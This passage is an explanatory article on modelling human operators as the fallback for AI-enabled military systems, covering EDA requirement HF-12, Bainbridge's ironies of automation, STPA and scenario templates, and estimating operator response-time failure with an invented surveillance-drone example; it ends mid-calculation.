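# Modelling the human operator as the fallback for AI-enabled military systems

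## What it means to rely on a human when the machine fails

Many military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), from uncrewed aircraft to the combat systems of warships, have a human operator. Designers often count on that person to supervise the system and to take over if its software or equipment fails. The operator is then the *fallback*, meaning whatever takes over a function when the part that normally performs it fails. If a single machine failure would lead to harm unless the operator steps in, the operator is the *main redundancy*. Designers who rely on the operator in this way assume that the operator will prevent the harm, and that assumption can be wrong. They can examine it by modelling, which means describing in advance the circumstances in which the machine fails and the operator must act, then estimating how often the operator would succeed.

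*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a European Defence Agency white paper dated 9 May 2025, recommends this kind of modelling. The agency is the EU body through which member states cooperate on military capabilities. In the chapter on human factors, the discipline that fits equipment and work to people's abilities and limits, the agency's working group observes that designers frequently use the human as the main form of redundancy. The group argues that this role must not overload people or leave them out of touch with what the system is doing, and that it must come with adequate training. It calls for "scenario-based modelling" at strategic, operational and tactical levels. A scenario here is a written sequence of events that specifies what fails, what state the operator is in and how much time there is to act.

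The group condensed the passage into requirement HF-12, one of 18 human factors requirements. It has two lists of conditions to model, both open-ended:

- normal operations: fatigue, boredom, rest periods and breaks;
- non-normal operations: incapacitation, connection loss, technology failure, failure of the communications link, cyber-security threat.

Modelling "is required" in the passage but only "should be considered" in requirement HF-12, so a developer could satisfy HF-12 by considering modelling and deciding against it. HF-12 also contains no method and no pass mark.

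Elsewhere in the chapter the working group warns against "relying solely on humans as the ultimate failsafe for unexpected events", because AI is still in its relative infancy. It would rather have people and machines work together so that the whole system adapts. This warning about how designers ought to build systems is compatible with HF-12, which concerns what they should do about the many designs in which a person is the last safeguard anyway.

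Volunteers from defence ministries, industry and universities wrote the white paper after a workshop in September 2023 and offered it as "food for thought", without any obligation for member states. They reached the human factors requirements by discussion over some months and say this was not a formal requirements process. EU defence ministries approved the paper on 9 December 2024, according to the catalogue of Delft University of Technology, which lists it as Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues, *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence*. The EU's AI Act is law, but it exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. HF-12 therefore has only the force a ministry chooses to give it, for instance by writing it into a contract.

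### Redundancy and its four conditions

In engineering, redundancy is the "provision of more than one means for performing a function" (International Electrotechnical Commission, Electropedia, *redundancy*, 2015). A note to the entry adds that the additional means can be deliberately different, which makes it less likely that both fail in the same way. A person is very different from a computer, and this is much of the appeal of a human fallback. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, compare the two as drivers. People fail at the wheel because they are tired or distracted, whereas a self-driving car does not fall asleep but may hit an unusual object that any attentive driver would have seen.

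A backup is not enough by itself. In 1988 guidance for large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed redundancy as one of several fail-safe principles, alongside the independence of systems from one another and failure warnings, and cautioned that a single principle is seldom adequate. The guidance that replaced it, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), is also voluntary. It has separate sections on flight crew action and on failures with a common cause, and it follows an instruction from Congress that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and how long pilots, as the human fallback, take to respond to them.

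A fallback must detect the failure, be able to reach the controls, be able to do the task, and not fail from the same cause as the part it replaces. A human operator meets each of these conditions less easily than a standby generator does. With the generator, a relay senses that the mains supply has gone, a switch connects the generator to the circuit, the generator has the fuel and capacity to carry the load, and it is kept out of the basement, where a flood that cut off the mains could also disable it.

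Detecting the failure is a weak point in relying on a human operator. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, drew on Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the system, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond correction. Frizell and Weir point out that a complex software system may produce an unacceptable result while working exactly as programmed. An alarm that monitors components would not detect this problem, because no component has failed.

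A pilot in a cockpit can easily reach the controls, but a remote operator reaches them through a radio or satellite link, so the link is part of the fallback. The operator must also be present, conscious and free to pay attention. On a warship with a reduced crew, taking over from a failed system may well be somebody's secondary duty. Frizell and Weir describe how putting an automatic recovery system between the machine and the person makes the person the third line of defence, called on only after the recovery system has failed too, when more damage has been done and less time is left.

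To do a task, an operator needs both skill and an understanding of the current situation, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in at once acts on minimal information. She concluded that manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. Failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures in between, responses that operators have practised often on a realistic simulator may give them some extra time.

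The last condition, independence, looks like the operator's strength and often is. But a shell that disables a ship's automation also fills the compartment with smoke, and an attacker who falsifies sensor data deceives the person who reads the display along with the software. Cases of this kind are *common-cause failures*. A little notation helps here. Let M stand for a failure of the machine that will cause harm unless the operator acts, and H for the operator's failure to act correctly in time. The probability of harm is then

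P(harm) = P(M) × P(H | M),

where P(H | M) is the probability that the operator fails *given that* the machine has failed. Each occasion on which the machine fails and the fallback must act is a *demand*, and P(H | M) is the *failure on demand*. A designer who tests rested operators on an ordinary day estimates something else, namely how often people fail at the task in general. The failure on demand will usually be higher, because machines tend to fail in the difficult cases.

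### The cases that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's paper explains why the difficult cases are left to the human. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to automate the operator away, and they succeed where they can specify the task in advance, which covers the frequent, well-understood cases. The operator is left with the rare cases they could not think how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers often give little thought to how to support the person who has to do them.

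The division also weakens the operator's ability to handle those rare cases. In studies of process control, experienced operators changed a plant's output to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and oscillated around it. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Yet operators take over when something is already wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs help,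 may need the greatest investment in training.

She did not claim that automation always makes operators perform worse. One study she reviewed found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned further ahead in aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. Automation helps the operator in an emergency if it keeps working, but the trouble arises when the automation itself fails.

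Bainbridge's paper is more than forty years old and its evidence comes mainly from industry, so it may not carry over to AI on a battlefield. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, revisited it with case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persist. For warships, Frizell and Weir identify much the same problems: a situation too complex for the automation, an operator who was not involved beforehand, and faded skills. Their recommendations go further than Bainbridge's. They adapt a six-level scale from road vehicles and would avoid the two levels at which the automation is in control but a person must monitor it or take over outside certain conditions. In their view, a function should either stay under the operator's control, with automation as an aid, or run entirely by itself, with no human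 rescue assumed even when it fails. They accept planned handovers in cars because a car can pull over if the driver is not ready, an option that a ship that has just taken battle damage does not have.

Their paper reports no trials of its own and relies on established findings and the comparison with cars. They limit their advice by conceding that complex systems fail in ways nobody predicted, and that people will then depend on a human to put things right. Designers who follow this advice keep the operator on the ship but leave the operator out of the calculation, so the function must be acceptably safe with P(H | M) set to 1. Some functions will pass that test. For the others, either the design must change or somebody must find out what the operator can actually contribute.

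### Three positions of the operator

How much an operator can contribute depends on where the design places them. Three positions are common, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Position | Usual label | If the operator does nothing | Value as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | In the loop | The machine does not act | Can stop a wrong action, but offers no protection where waiting is itself dangerous |
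| Supervises and can interrupt | On the loop | The machine carries on, with any fault it has | Depends on the operator detecting the fault and acting in time |
| Sets limits before launch | Out of the loop after launch | The machine carries on until an onboard limit or the end of its task stops it | None after launch; an onboard function has to take over |

The European Defence Agency's working group uses these labels, along with "human-in-command" for a further form of oversight. It also uses "out of the loop" in a second sense, common in human factors, for an operator who formally has control but has lost track of events. A supervisor assigned to be on the loop can therefore be out of the loop in this second sense. One person may also hold different positions for different functions, such as approving every weapon release while only supervising navigation. For that reason, Frizell and Weir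 advise against giving a whole vessel a single level of autonomy.

Requiring the operator's approval protects less than it seems to when the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster. This arrangement looks safest because the machine does not act unless the operator approves. But Bainbridge argued that in such cases the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the military adopted the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear on what basis the operator would overrule it.

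According to Bloomberg News, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure, and the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human initiates actions today. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine a possible future. Adopting such systems would move the operator from the first row of the table to the second.

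### Fatigue and boredom as normal operation

HF-12 lists fatigue and boredom under normal operations, alongside rest periods and breaks. Normal operation means that the system is working as its designers intended, which it can do while its operator grows tired or bored, though this may seem odd to someone used to thinking of a drowsy operator as a malfunction. The roster produces fatigue, since whoever has the last hours of a night watch will be less alert than at the start. Boredom comes from the machine's reliability, which leaves its supervisor with little to do. If the machine is improved, the operator has to step in less often but may also be less ready each time. Breaks are scheduled too, and the watch is left uncovered during them unless someone else takes over.

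Fatigue differs from incapacitation and link loss because it is certain to occur on a long watch. An analyst can ask how often the other two happen, but for fatigue the useful questions are how severe it becomes and at what hour. A probability of failure on demand that assumes an alert operator applies only to the best part of the shift, and a designer who uses it for the whole shift understates the risk. The base case should therefore include the tired or bored operator.

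Bainbridge's half-hour limit applied even to highly motivated people, so discipline and a sense of what is at stake cannot be relied on to keep tired soldiers watchful. She also reported that the old remedy of making operators keep a log fails, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers therefore cannot depend on an instruction to stay alert, and need a system that copes when the operator is not alert. The working group would similarly treat what investigators used to call human error as an error of the whole system of people, equipment and organisation. If a supervisor misses an alarm in the ninth hour of a watch, the length of the watch and the design of the alarm are part of the explanation.

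The two lists in HF-12 also have to be combined. Technology failures, broken links and cyber attacks can happen at any point in a shift, so the operator who has to deal with them may be tired or inattentive. A scenario in which the link fails while a fresh operator is looking straight at the screen is a legitimate test, but it is the easiest version of that failure.

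## Finding the functions that rest on the operator and writing the scenarios

A system's designers may never document that the operator is its main redundancy. Analysts can find this dependence by going through the system's functions one by one and working out what would happen if nobody were at the controls. They can then write scenarios for the functions that depend on the operator.

### The removal test

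In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, a paper from the University of York and the defence company BAE Systems, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly advise safety engineers to begin by leaving out everything that is in the system purely for safety, including an operator whose only job is to step in when something goes wrong. Engineers should give people responsibilities only once it is clear that the system needs them to. Otherwise "the operator will prevent that" becomes the answer to every hazard. Anyone who gives this answer has to show that the operator will reliably prevent the hazard, and they find that discussions of autonomous systems often omit this evidence.

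The analyst lists the functions. For each one, the analyst assumes that the part that normally performs it has failed and that the operator is absent, then records what would still prevent harm. If nothing would, the function rests on the operator.

This example uses an invented system and invented figures. One operator on an eight-hour shift supervises four unarmed surveillance aircraft, and an AI planner chooses their routes. Crewed helicopters fly through the same area in a corridor that the surveillance aircraft must stay out of.

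| Function | Normally performed by | What still prevents harm without the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each aircraft in stable flight | Autopilot | A second autopilot |
| Keep the four aircraft apart | AI route planner | Each aircraft has its own altitude band |
| Bring each aircraft home with enough fuel | AI route planner | An automatic return at a fixed fuel level |
| Keep the aircraft out of the helicopter corridor | AI route planner | Nothing |

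The fourth function rests on the operator because this design has no geofence, an onboard function that turns an aircraft away from a forbidden area without a command.

Suppose that about once in 1,000 flight hours an aircraft heads for the corridor, and that the operator then has 60 seconds to turn it. Suppose also that at most one incursion in 100,000 flight hours is tolerable. With M for the machine's failure and H for the operator's,

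1/1,000 × P(H | M) ≤ 1/100,000, so P(H | M) ≤ 0.01.

The operator may fail on at most one demand in 100. This limit is an average over all demands, including those that arrive when the operator is tired or the link is down. If all four aircraft fly for the whole shift, the operator supervises 32 flight hours per shift and faces a demand about once in 31 shifts. An operator who works 200 shifts a year would face about six demands, each without warning.

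Alexander and colleagues accept that an aircraft with nobody on board can leave some margin for extra risk, but they warn that people tend to use the same margin several times over, for instance to justify less reliable components and then again to justify a less rigorous process. The invented system has little margin because the people at risk are in the helicopters.

The removal test covers only the functions on the list, but operators also do things that nobody listed. Alexander and colleagues point out that following a procedure takes interpretation and judgement, and that under pressure people will step outside their defined roles. An operator may also explain the aircraft's behaviour to air traffic control. The test can therefore understate how much a system depends on its operator, though it is still a good way to find the clear cases.

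### Where the system ends

The answers in the last column depend on what counts as part of the system. If the analyst includes only the aircraft and its software, the operator is part of the environment, like the weather. The analyst can then treat the turn command as an outside input and assume it will arrive, so the corridor looks protected without anyone having to show that the protection works.

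Alexander and colleagues suggest a wider boundary, which they call a "Combined Autonomous System", that includes the vehicle, its control interface and one responsible operator. Within this boundary, a missed turn is a failure of the system, and the designer has to account for it. From outside, the combination looks the same as a crewed aircraft, so the top-level requirement to stay out of the corridor can stay the same when the pilot moves to the ground.

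They describe this boundary as basically adequate and prefer a model of the whole system, though they concede such models are difficult to build. For the surveillance aircraft, a whole-system model might include an air traffic controller who watches the corridor on radar. The controller could notice the stray aircraft first, but could only call the operator. The function still rests on the operator, who would have to turn the aircraft.

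The definition of harm also affects which functions rest on the operator. In the invented example the harm is an incursion, so a helicopter crew that sees the aircraft and swerves has acted too late to prevent it. If the harm were a collision, the crew's lookout would be a second safeguard. It is sensible to start with the combined boundary and widen it for each function that turns out to rest on the operator, because someone outside the boundary may be able to help.

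### Tracing unsafe commands

An analyst can test four functions with a pencil. A larger system needs a method that makes it harder to overlook something. One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for accidents in the way people and machines control a system, whether or not a component has broken. Its standard guide for people starting on a real project is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In teaching slides, Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

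1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who commands what and which information comes back.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Identify the loss scenarios, which explain how those unsafe actions could come about.

In the drawing of the surveillance system, the operator is at the top, with the ground station, route planner, autopilot and aircraft below. Commands travel down, and positions and planned routes travel back up. Thomas distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe, and an analyst can apply each to the operator's turn command.

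| How the command is unsafe | The turn command in the invented system |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not turn an aircraft that is heading for the corridor |
| Given | The operator turns an aircraft that was on a safe course, and the turn takes it into the corridor |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The operator turns the aircraft after the 60 seconds have run out |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator hands control back to the planner too soon, and the aircraft resumes its old heading |

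An analyst who considers only a failure to react would find the first row and perhaps the third. The last row also affects what counts as success, because sending a turn command is not enough if the aircraft heads for the corridor again a minute later.

Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives a model for wording these entries: "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". It includes the controller, the command and the circumstances that make the command dangerous. He wants loss scenarios to have a similarly formal structure, so that beginners do not get stuck and reviewers can find gaps.

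In the fourth step, analysts often find that the controller believes something false. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a touchdown signal, so the computer treated the lander as on the ground and disabled the thrusters, and the lander crashed. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe software that shut down a spacecraft's descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor. The slides distinguish safety from reliability to argue that preventing component failures is not enough.

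A human operator can be misled in the same way. For example, the map might show the route the planner intends instead of the track the aircraft is flying. The operator then believes the aircraft is on course and sends no command, even though the map is working as designed.

Thomas converts unsafe control actions into requirements of the form "Controller X shall provide CMD Y when D". Software engineers can build to such a requirement, but writing it down does not ensure that an operator will meet it. The designer has to provide whatever the operator needs to do so, which here would include a map showing the aircraft's true track. VTT, the Finnish research centre, has published a step-by-step guide with an optional extension for human-machine interaction and a scoring scheme for identifying the most critical results.

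### Harel's criticism of STPA

A scoring scheme is useful because the lists grow long, as Harel (2026) complains in *STPD*. The number of possible system states rises exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, so nobody can list every unsafe control action in a complex system. Harel also objects that STPA assumes engineers can identify most dangerous scenarios during design. He argues that in modern systems, AI components change their behaviour and people in different places come to understand the same situation differently.

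Harel proposes that designers define a limited number of operating scenarios. While running, the system would check that every part is working to the same scenario and switch to a safe mode if any part is not. One of his examples is an accident at Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery of a GPS unit, and the unit reset, replacing the target's coordinates with its own position. Harel attributes the accident to a mismatch between the unit's mode and the task, with no hardware or software malfunction in the classic sense.

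Harel is right that an analysis goes out of date, and the team should repeat it if a software update changes how the route planner behaves. His point about numbers is weaker when the removal test has already narrowed the work to a few functions, because the analyst can concentrate on the commands that serve them. His alternative also depends on someone defining the scenarios well in advance, as he acknowledges. Designers often rely on an operator because the machine cannot reach a safe state by itself, so a safe mode may not exist. Harel says his framework still needs to be formalised and empirically validated, so for now it is better used as a reminder to look for mismatched modes than as a replacement for STPA.

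### Following the exchanges between person and machine

When an AI system mainly gives the operator information or advice, it helps to study what passes between them. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a five-step method for doing this early in a design. They start from the OODA loop, which describes decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The human and the machine each have a loop, and the two may run at very different speeds.

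The analyst first draws the operator's and the AI system's activities in parallel lanes and marks every point at which one passes something to the other. The analyst then applies a general list of possible failures to each exchange and adapts those failures to the specific system. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Part of the list concerns the person, who may use the machine's output as the designer intended, or may misuse, abuse or disuse it. The rest concerns the machine:

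- *accuracy*: how likely an acceptable output is;
- *bias*: whether the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern;
- *variability*: whether the same input always gives the same output;
- *stability*: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- *uncertainty*: how the system handles doubtful inputs and reports its own confidence;
- *robustness*: whether performance declines gradually near the limits of the conditions the system was designed for.

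Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary air traffic control assistant that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A controller handling a complex situation under a high workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the imaginary system, the recommendation might keep changing, or the controller might need too long to understand it. If this happens several times, the controller may start to ignore the assistant, which is disuse. Or the controller may accept a recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse. Tracing backwards, Larwood and colleagues find that possible causes are data at the edge of the system's operating conditions and a planner that overreacts to small changes.

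The surveillance system could have a similar weakness. If its planner redraws the routes every few seconds as the wind shifts, the operator may stop reading the changes and miss the one that leads into the corridor. The planner's ordinary behaviour would then have gradually weakened the operator's ability to detect a failure, long before that ability was needed.

Larwood and colleagues' method is much less developed than STPA. It concentrates on the middle three steps and leaves the details of the tracing to the analyst, and they say it does not replace human factors or safety engineering. STPA is better for finding which commands are safety-critical and who can give them, especially if commanders and several machines are involved. The paired loops are better suited to an AI adviser whose output the operator has to interpret, because their questions deal directly with changeable or overconfident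 output. For a function that rests on the operator, an analyst can use STPA to find the critical commands, then apply Larwood and colleagues' questions to the information the operator needs to give them. The results of both methods can be used to write scenarios for estimating the probability of failure on demand, which neither method provides.

### A template for one scenario

The following template contains what an analyst needs for such an estimate. The right-hand column is the base scenario for the invented system.

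| Element | Base scenario |
|---|---|
| Function | Keep the aircraft out of the helicopter corridor |
| Demand | While avoiding bad weather, the planner directs one aircraft towards the corridor and reports no fault |
| Operator's state | Seventh hour of an eight-hour shift in which nothing has required action |
| Link and displays | Link working; map showing all four aircraft; camera picture from a different aircraft enlarged |
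| Cues | The aircraft's track on the map bends towards the corridor; no alarm sounds |
| Time available | 60 seconds from the moment the aircraft turns towards the corridor |
| Success criterion | The aircraft stays outside the corridor and does not turn back towards it |

The cues row should list what the operator would see or hear. An analyst who writes "route planner fault" there gives the operator a diagnosis that the display does not provide, and leaves out the time needed to reach one. The clock should start when the machine fails. If the operator had 60 seconds from the failure and an alarm sounded after 20, only 40 would remain, but a scenario timed from the alarm would wrongly allow the full 60.

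The success criterion describes what happens to the aircraft, because a criterion such as "the operator responds to the situation" would count a turn in the wrong direction as a success. The template also makes scenarios easy to compare. For example, the analyst can estimate how much an alarm helps by adding one and keeping everything else the same.

### Working through the drone case study

The European Defence Agency's working group published a human factors case study alongside its white paper. It is a story written partly for readers unfamiliar with military operations, and an analyst has to do some work to turn it into scenarios.

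A soldier flies a small armed drone using video in a head-mounted display. If the drone loses the signal, its autonomous mode can finish the approach to an armoured vehicle. She is using the technology in the field for the third time. A teammate shares her video feed, receives pictures from another aircraft and watches the sky for hostile drones. The onboard AI cannot distinguish friendly vehicles from hostile ones, so she has to be certain that the autonomous mode is off while she flies over her own forces. Later she switches it on and has to confirm both the mode and the target in the interface. The video cuts out when the drone is several hundred metres from the vehicle, further away than she has experienced before. Her teammate then tells her that the drone has immobilised the vehicle.

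The function to examine is keeping the drone from attacking friendly forces. Nothing on board does this without the operator, because the AI cannot recognise a friendly vehicle and she gives both confirmations. She is therefore the main redundancy, but she can stop the drone only while the link works. Once the link is lost, her probability of failure on demand is 1, however skilled or alert she is. The working group reaches the same conclusion when it calls for a "human-before-the-loop approach", with rules and recovery priorities settled in advance.

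The story therefore contains two situations that an analyst should separate. In the first, the drone is over friendly forces, the autonomous mode is on by mistake, and the signal is about to fail. The operator can still correct this, so it is a proper scenario for estimating her performance. In the second, the link has gone and the drone is following the wrong vehicle. She cannot respond, so estimating her performance is pointless, and the remedy has to be in the drone or in decisions made before the link was lost.

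For the first situation, the story provides the function, part of the operator's state and a good deal about the displays. Her decision becomes more urgent as the vehicles approach, but the working group does not specify how much time she has to make it. The group also leaves out how long she has been on duty and when she last slept, although the story ends with her next drone ready to fly. Because the story ends well, it never tests the safeguard. An analyst would need a version in which the mode indicator is misleading or she has misread it.

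The gaps lead to questions for the designers:

- How can an operator in a head-mounted display check the current mode at a glance? The interface announces the autonomous mode when she switches it on, but the working group warns that the level of autonomy may be unclear to operators, as may the moments at which they can take back control.
- When the link fails, does the display show whether the cause is a malfunction, distance or jamming? Without feedback, the operator cannot even tell whether the drone is still heading for the target.
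- Does she know what it will do next? The possibilities that the working group lists include continuing, hovering until the link returns, aborting and self-destructing. In a related use case, the European Defence Agency's group recommends that the interface show both the loss of connection and the weapon's likely intention.
- If the AI loses track of the vehicle, will it look for the same one or choose another? The operator needs to know this before she enables the mode.
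- Can the interface estimate the AI's chance of success in current conditions? She had to decide with dust clouds in the air and the vehicles moving fast, both of which might be difficult for the AI.

The design also relies on a second human, the teammate, who is easy to overlook. After the link fails, everything the operator knows about her drone comes through the teammate, who must also watch the sky. If the teammate is busy with a hostile drone, the operator has no information about her own. The analyst should therefore apply the removal test to the teammate too.

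The working group also wants agreement on how to divide responsibility fairly between operators and the programmers, manufacturers and buyers of the technology. Alexander and colleagues similarly worry that their own combined boundary can lead to "one operator, one site of blame". A scenario that records the displays, the link and the operator's hours on duty makes it easier to see which part of a failure comes from the design.

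### Choosing which scenarios to write

A team can write only a limited number of scenarios, so it needs reasons for choosing them. Accident records are a good place to start because they contain combinations of circumstances that the team might not think of. Two examples are the fuel emergency used by Larwood and colleagues and the Kandahar battery. But accident records are a poor guide to how often operators succeed, because when an operator intervenes successfully there is usually no accident to record.

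Operators' own accounts fill in some of what the manual leaves out. Alexander and colleagues describe research on the flight progress strips that air traffic controllers use to keep track of aircraft. One experiment found that working without the strips caused few problems in the short term. A qualitative study found various longer-term uses that the experiment had not addressed. An analyst who relies on the manual could easily miss similar habits among drone operators, such as glancing at a colleague's screen to check a suspicious reading.

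Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, show how a small team can derive scenarios for a system that does not yet exist. They studied a proposed Australian command system in which one person would manage many uncrewed vehicles. They used as their model an experimental system that had let a single operator manage 17 vehicles in a 2018 exercise. They reviewed documents, interviewed six experts (two of whom were co-authors), attended a demonstration and worked through a checklist of 20 topics. They wrote a scenario wherever they saw a significant ethical risk, seven in all. The work took one full-time position for about three months, which they acknowledge limited how many people they could consult.

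Two of their scenarios are useful models for combining conditions. In one, a cyber attack disables the system while a single operator is managing 30 vehicles, which would normally take about 120 people. The operator has not performed the manual tasks for months. These conditions belong together because the automation that let one person manage 30 vehicles also meant that the operator stopped practising the manual tasks.

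The other scenario follows two operators through the same training exercise, one tired and one alert. The system detects the tired operator's high mental workload and starts assigning vehicles itself. It is programmed not to reassign vehicles that the operator has already tasked, so its choices get steadily worse, and the operator notices only when it is too late to change them without disruption. The alert operator approves every assignment and never encounters the problem. A feature meant to help a tired operator makes the outcome worse, which the designers would not have discovered by testing alert people. Both scenarios are suitable for discussion and training, but neither has a stated time limit, and an analyst would have to add times and a success criterion before estimating anything.

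Merging the overlapping entries in HF-12's two lists leaves about seven conditions, which make 21 possible pairs. The most important pairs are those whose conditions occur together for a reason. A quiet night shift produces both fatigue and boredom, and jamming can break the link just when the operator has most to do. Fatigue belongs in the base case, so it can go into most scenarios without special justification. If two conditions are both rare and have no common cause, the analyst can usually leave the pair out and note why.

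The scenarios should also include partial failures. In a use case about an AI-run sensor network, the European Defence Agency's group considers it unlikely that all the sensors would fail at once. If only some failed, the operators would lose part of the picture they are used to and need extra time to gather information from elsewhere. Where people are the main backup in such a system, the group wants them to train for different combinations of failures.

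The last thing to consider is the level at which events take place. In the European Defence Agency's white paper, a scenario combines a use case with one of three levels: strategic for long-term planning, operational for putting plans into effect with the available resources, and tactical for day-to-day activity, including on the battlefield. These scenarios are mainly for working out who is involved and which rules apply, so they are much less detailed than the template above. Five of the nine use cases that accompany the white paper are tactical.

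Scenarios about a human fallback also tend to be tactical, because the demand falls on one person at one console. But decisions made at the operational and strategic levels determine the state that person is in. In the invented system, an operational scenario might have two operators ill for a week while the others cover their shifts. A strategic one might have the ministry double the number of aircraft without hiring anyone. The analyst can use either to set the operator's state in a tactical scenario, and without them might assume a fully staffed roster, which seldom exists.

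A reviewer can spot some weaknesses in a finished set of scenarios without special knowledge of the system. If every scenario has a single failure, the team has probably worked down a list of components and missed the cases in which the parts work but the operator is misled. It is also a warning sign if the operator is alert in every scenario. If a scenario doesn't state how long the operator has to respond, the operator cannot fail it, because any operator will eventually respond correctly. The reviewer can also check whether any scenario ends badly.

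For the surveillance aircraft, a first set could consist of the base scenario and these variations, each with one or two elements changed so that the analyst can tell what caused a difference in the estimates:

- An alarm sounds when the aircraft turns towards the corridor.
- The operator is already dealing with a camera fault on another aircraft.
- A colleague has just taken over for a rest break and does not yet know the situation.
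- The operator has lost consciousness and nobody else is in the room.
- The link fails as the aircraft turns.
- An attacker has falsified the position shown on the map.
- A faulty map update sends two aircraft towards the corridor at the same time.

In the last variation, the operator has the same 60 seconds for two aircraft. The limit of 0.01 came from a calculation that treated demands as arriving one at a time, so the analyst cannot assume that an operator who meets it with one aircraft will also meet it with two.

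## Estimating whether the operator will act in time

A scenario specifies how long the operator has to respond. To estimate the probability of failure on demand, an analyst also needs to know how long the operator takes and how much that time varies from one occasion to the next. The first estimate for the invented surveillance system uses the base scenario, except that the operator is rested and alert instead of seven hours into a quiet shift. The analyst can later add the effects of fatigue, boredom and a failing link to this reference value.

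### Time needed and time available

The 60 seconds available in the example end when it becomes too late for a command to prevent harm, so the time the aircraft takes to turn is already deducted. The time needed is how long the operator takes to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the delay on the link. It ends when a correct command reaches the aircraft, so if the operator first turns the wrong aircraft, the time spent making and correcting that mistake is included.

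A typical response in the invented system might look like this:

| Part | What happens | Time (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator sees the track bend on the map | 12 s |
| Understanding | The operator realises that the aircraft is heading for the corridor and not just avoiding weather | 8 s |
| Deciding | The operator chooses a heading clear of both the corridor and the weather | 4 s |
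| Acting | The operator selects the aircraft and enters the heading | 4 s |
| Link delay | The aircraft's position travels to the map and the command travels back | 2 s |
| Total | | 30 s |

The breakdown helps designers find where they can save seconds. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, divide the operator's work into the four stages of the OODA loop and describe some long-established laws that apply to them. According to the Hick-Hyman law, people take longer to choose when they have more options, so a display that proposed one safe heading would probably shorten the decision. According to Fitts's law, pointing takes longer when the target is narrower or farther away, so a small button on the far side of the screen takes longer to reach. Wang and Pinto also describe a short period after one stimulus during which a person responds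 poorly to the next, which would matter if two aircraft turned towards the corridor together.

Counting only the decision itself underestimates the time an operator needs. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) tell nuclear risk analysts to include the time for reading instruments, gathering information, talking to colleagues and getting permission. In a military system, getting permission could take longer than everything else. If the surveillance operator had to call air traffic control before changing an aircraft's course, the 60 seconds might well run out during the call.

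The time margin is the time available minus the time needed. Whaley and colleagues distinguish five levels: inadequate time, when the margin is negative; barely adequate, when it is zero; nominal, when it is small; extra, when it is larger but still less than the time needed; and expansive, when it exceeds the time needed. In the example, the typical margin is 30 seconds, the same as the typical response time. Even with this margin, the operator will fail when the response is unusually slow, and typical times are not enough to estimate how often that will happen.

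### From a typical time to a probability

Response times are usually skewed, because an operator can rarely be much faster than usual but can easily be much slower. Analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow the normal bell curve. Two numbers define the distribution, the median and a measure of spread. In the example, the median is 30 seconds and the spread is 0.3, so about two thirds of responses take between 22 and 40 seconds.

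The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the time available by the median: 60/30 = 2.
2. Take the natural logarithm: ln 2 = 0.693.
3. Divide by the spread: 0.693/0.3 = 2.31. The limit is therefore 2.31 standard deviations above the middle of the curve.
4. Look up the share of a normal distribution that lies beyond 2.31, which is 0.0104.

With T for the time needed and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

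P(T > 60) = 1 − Φ(ln(60/30)/0.3) = 1 − Φ(2.31) ≈ 0.010.

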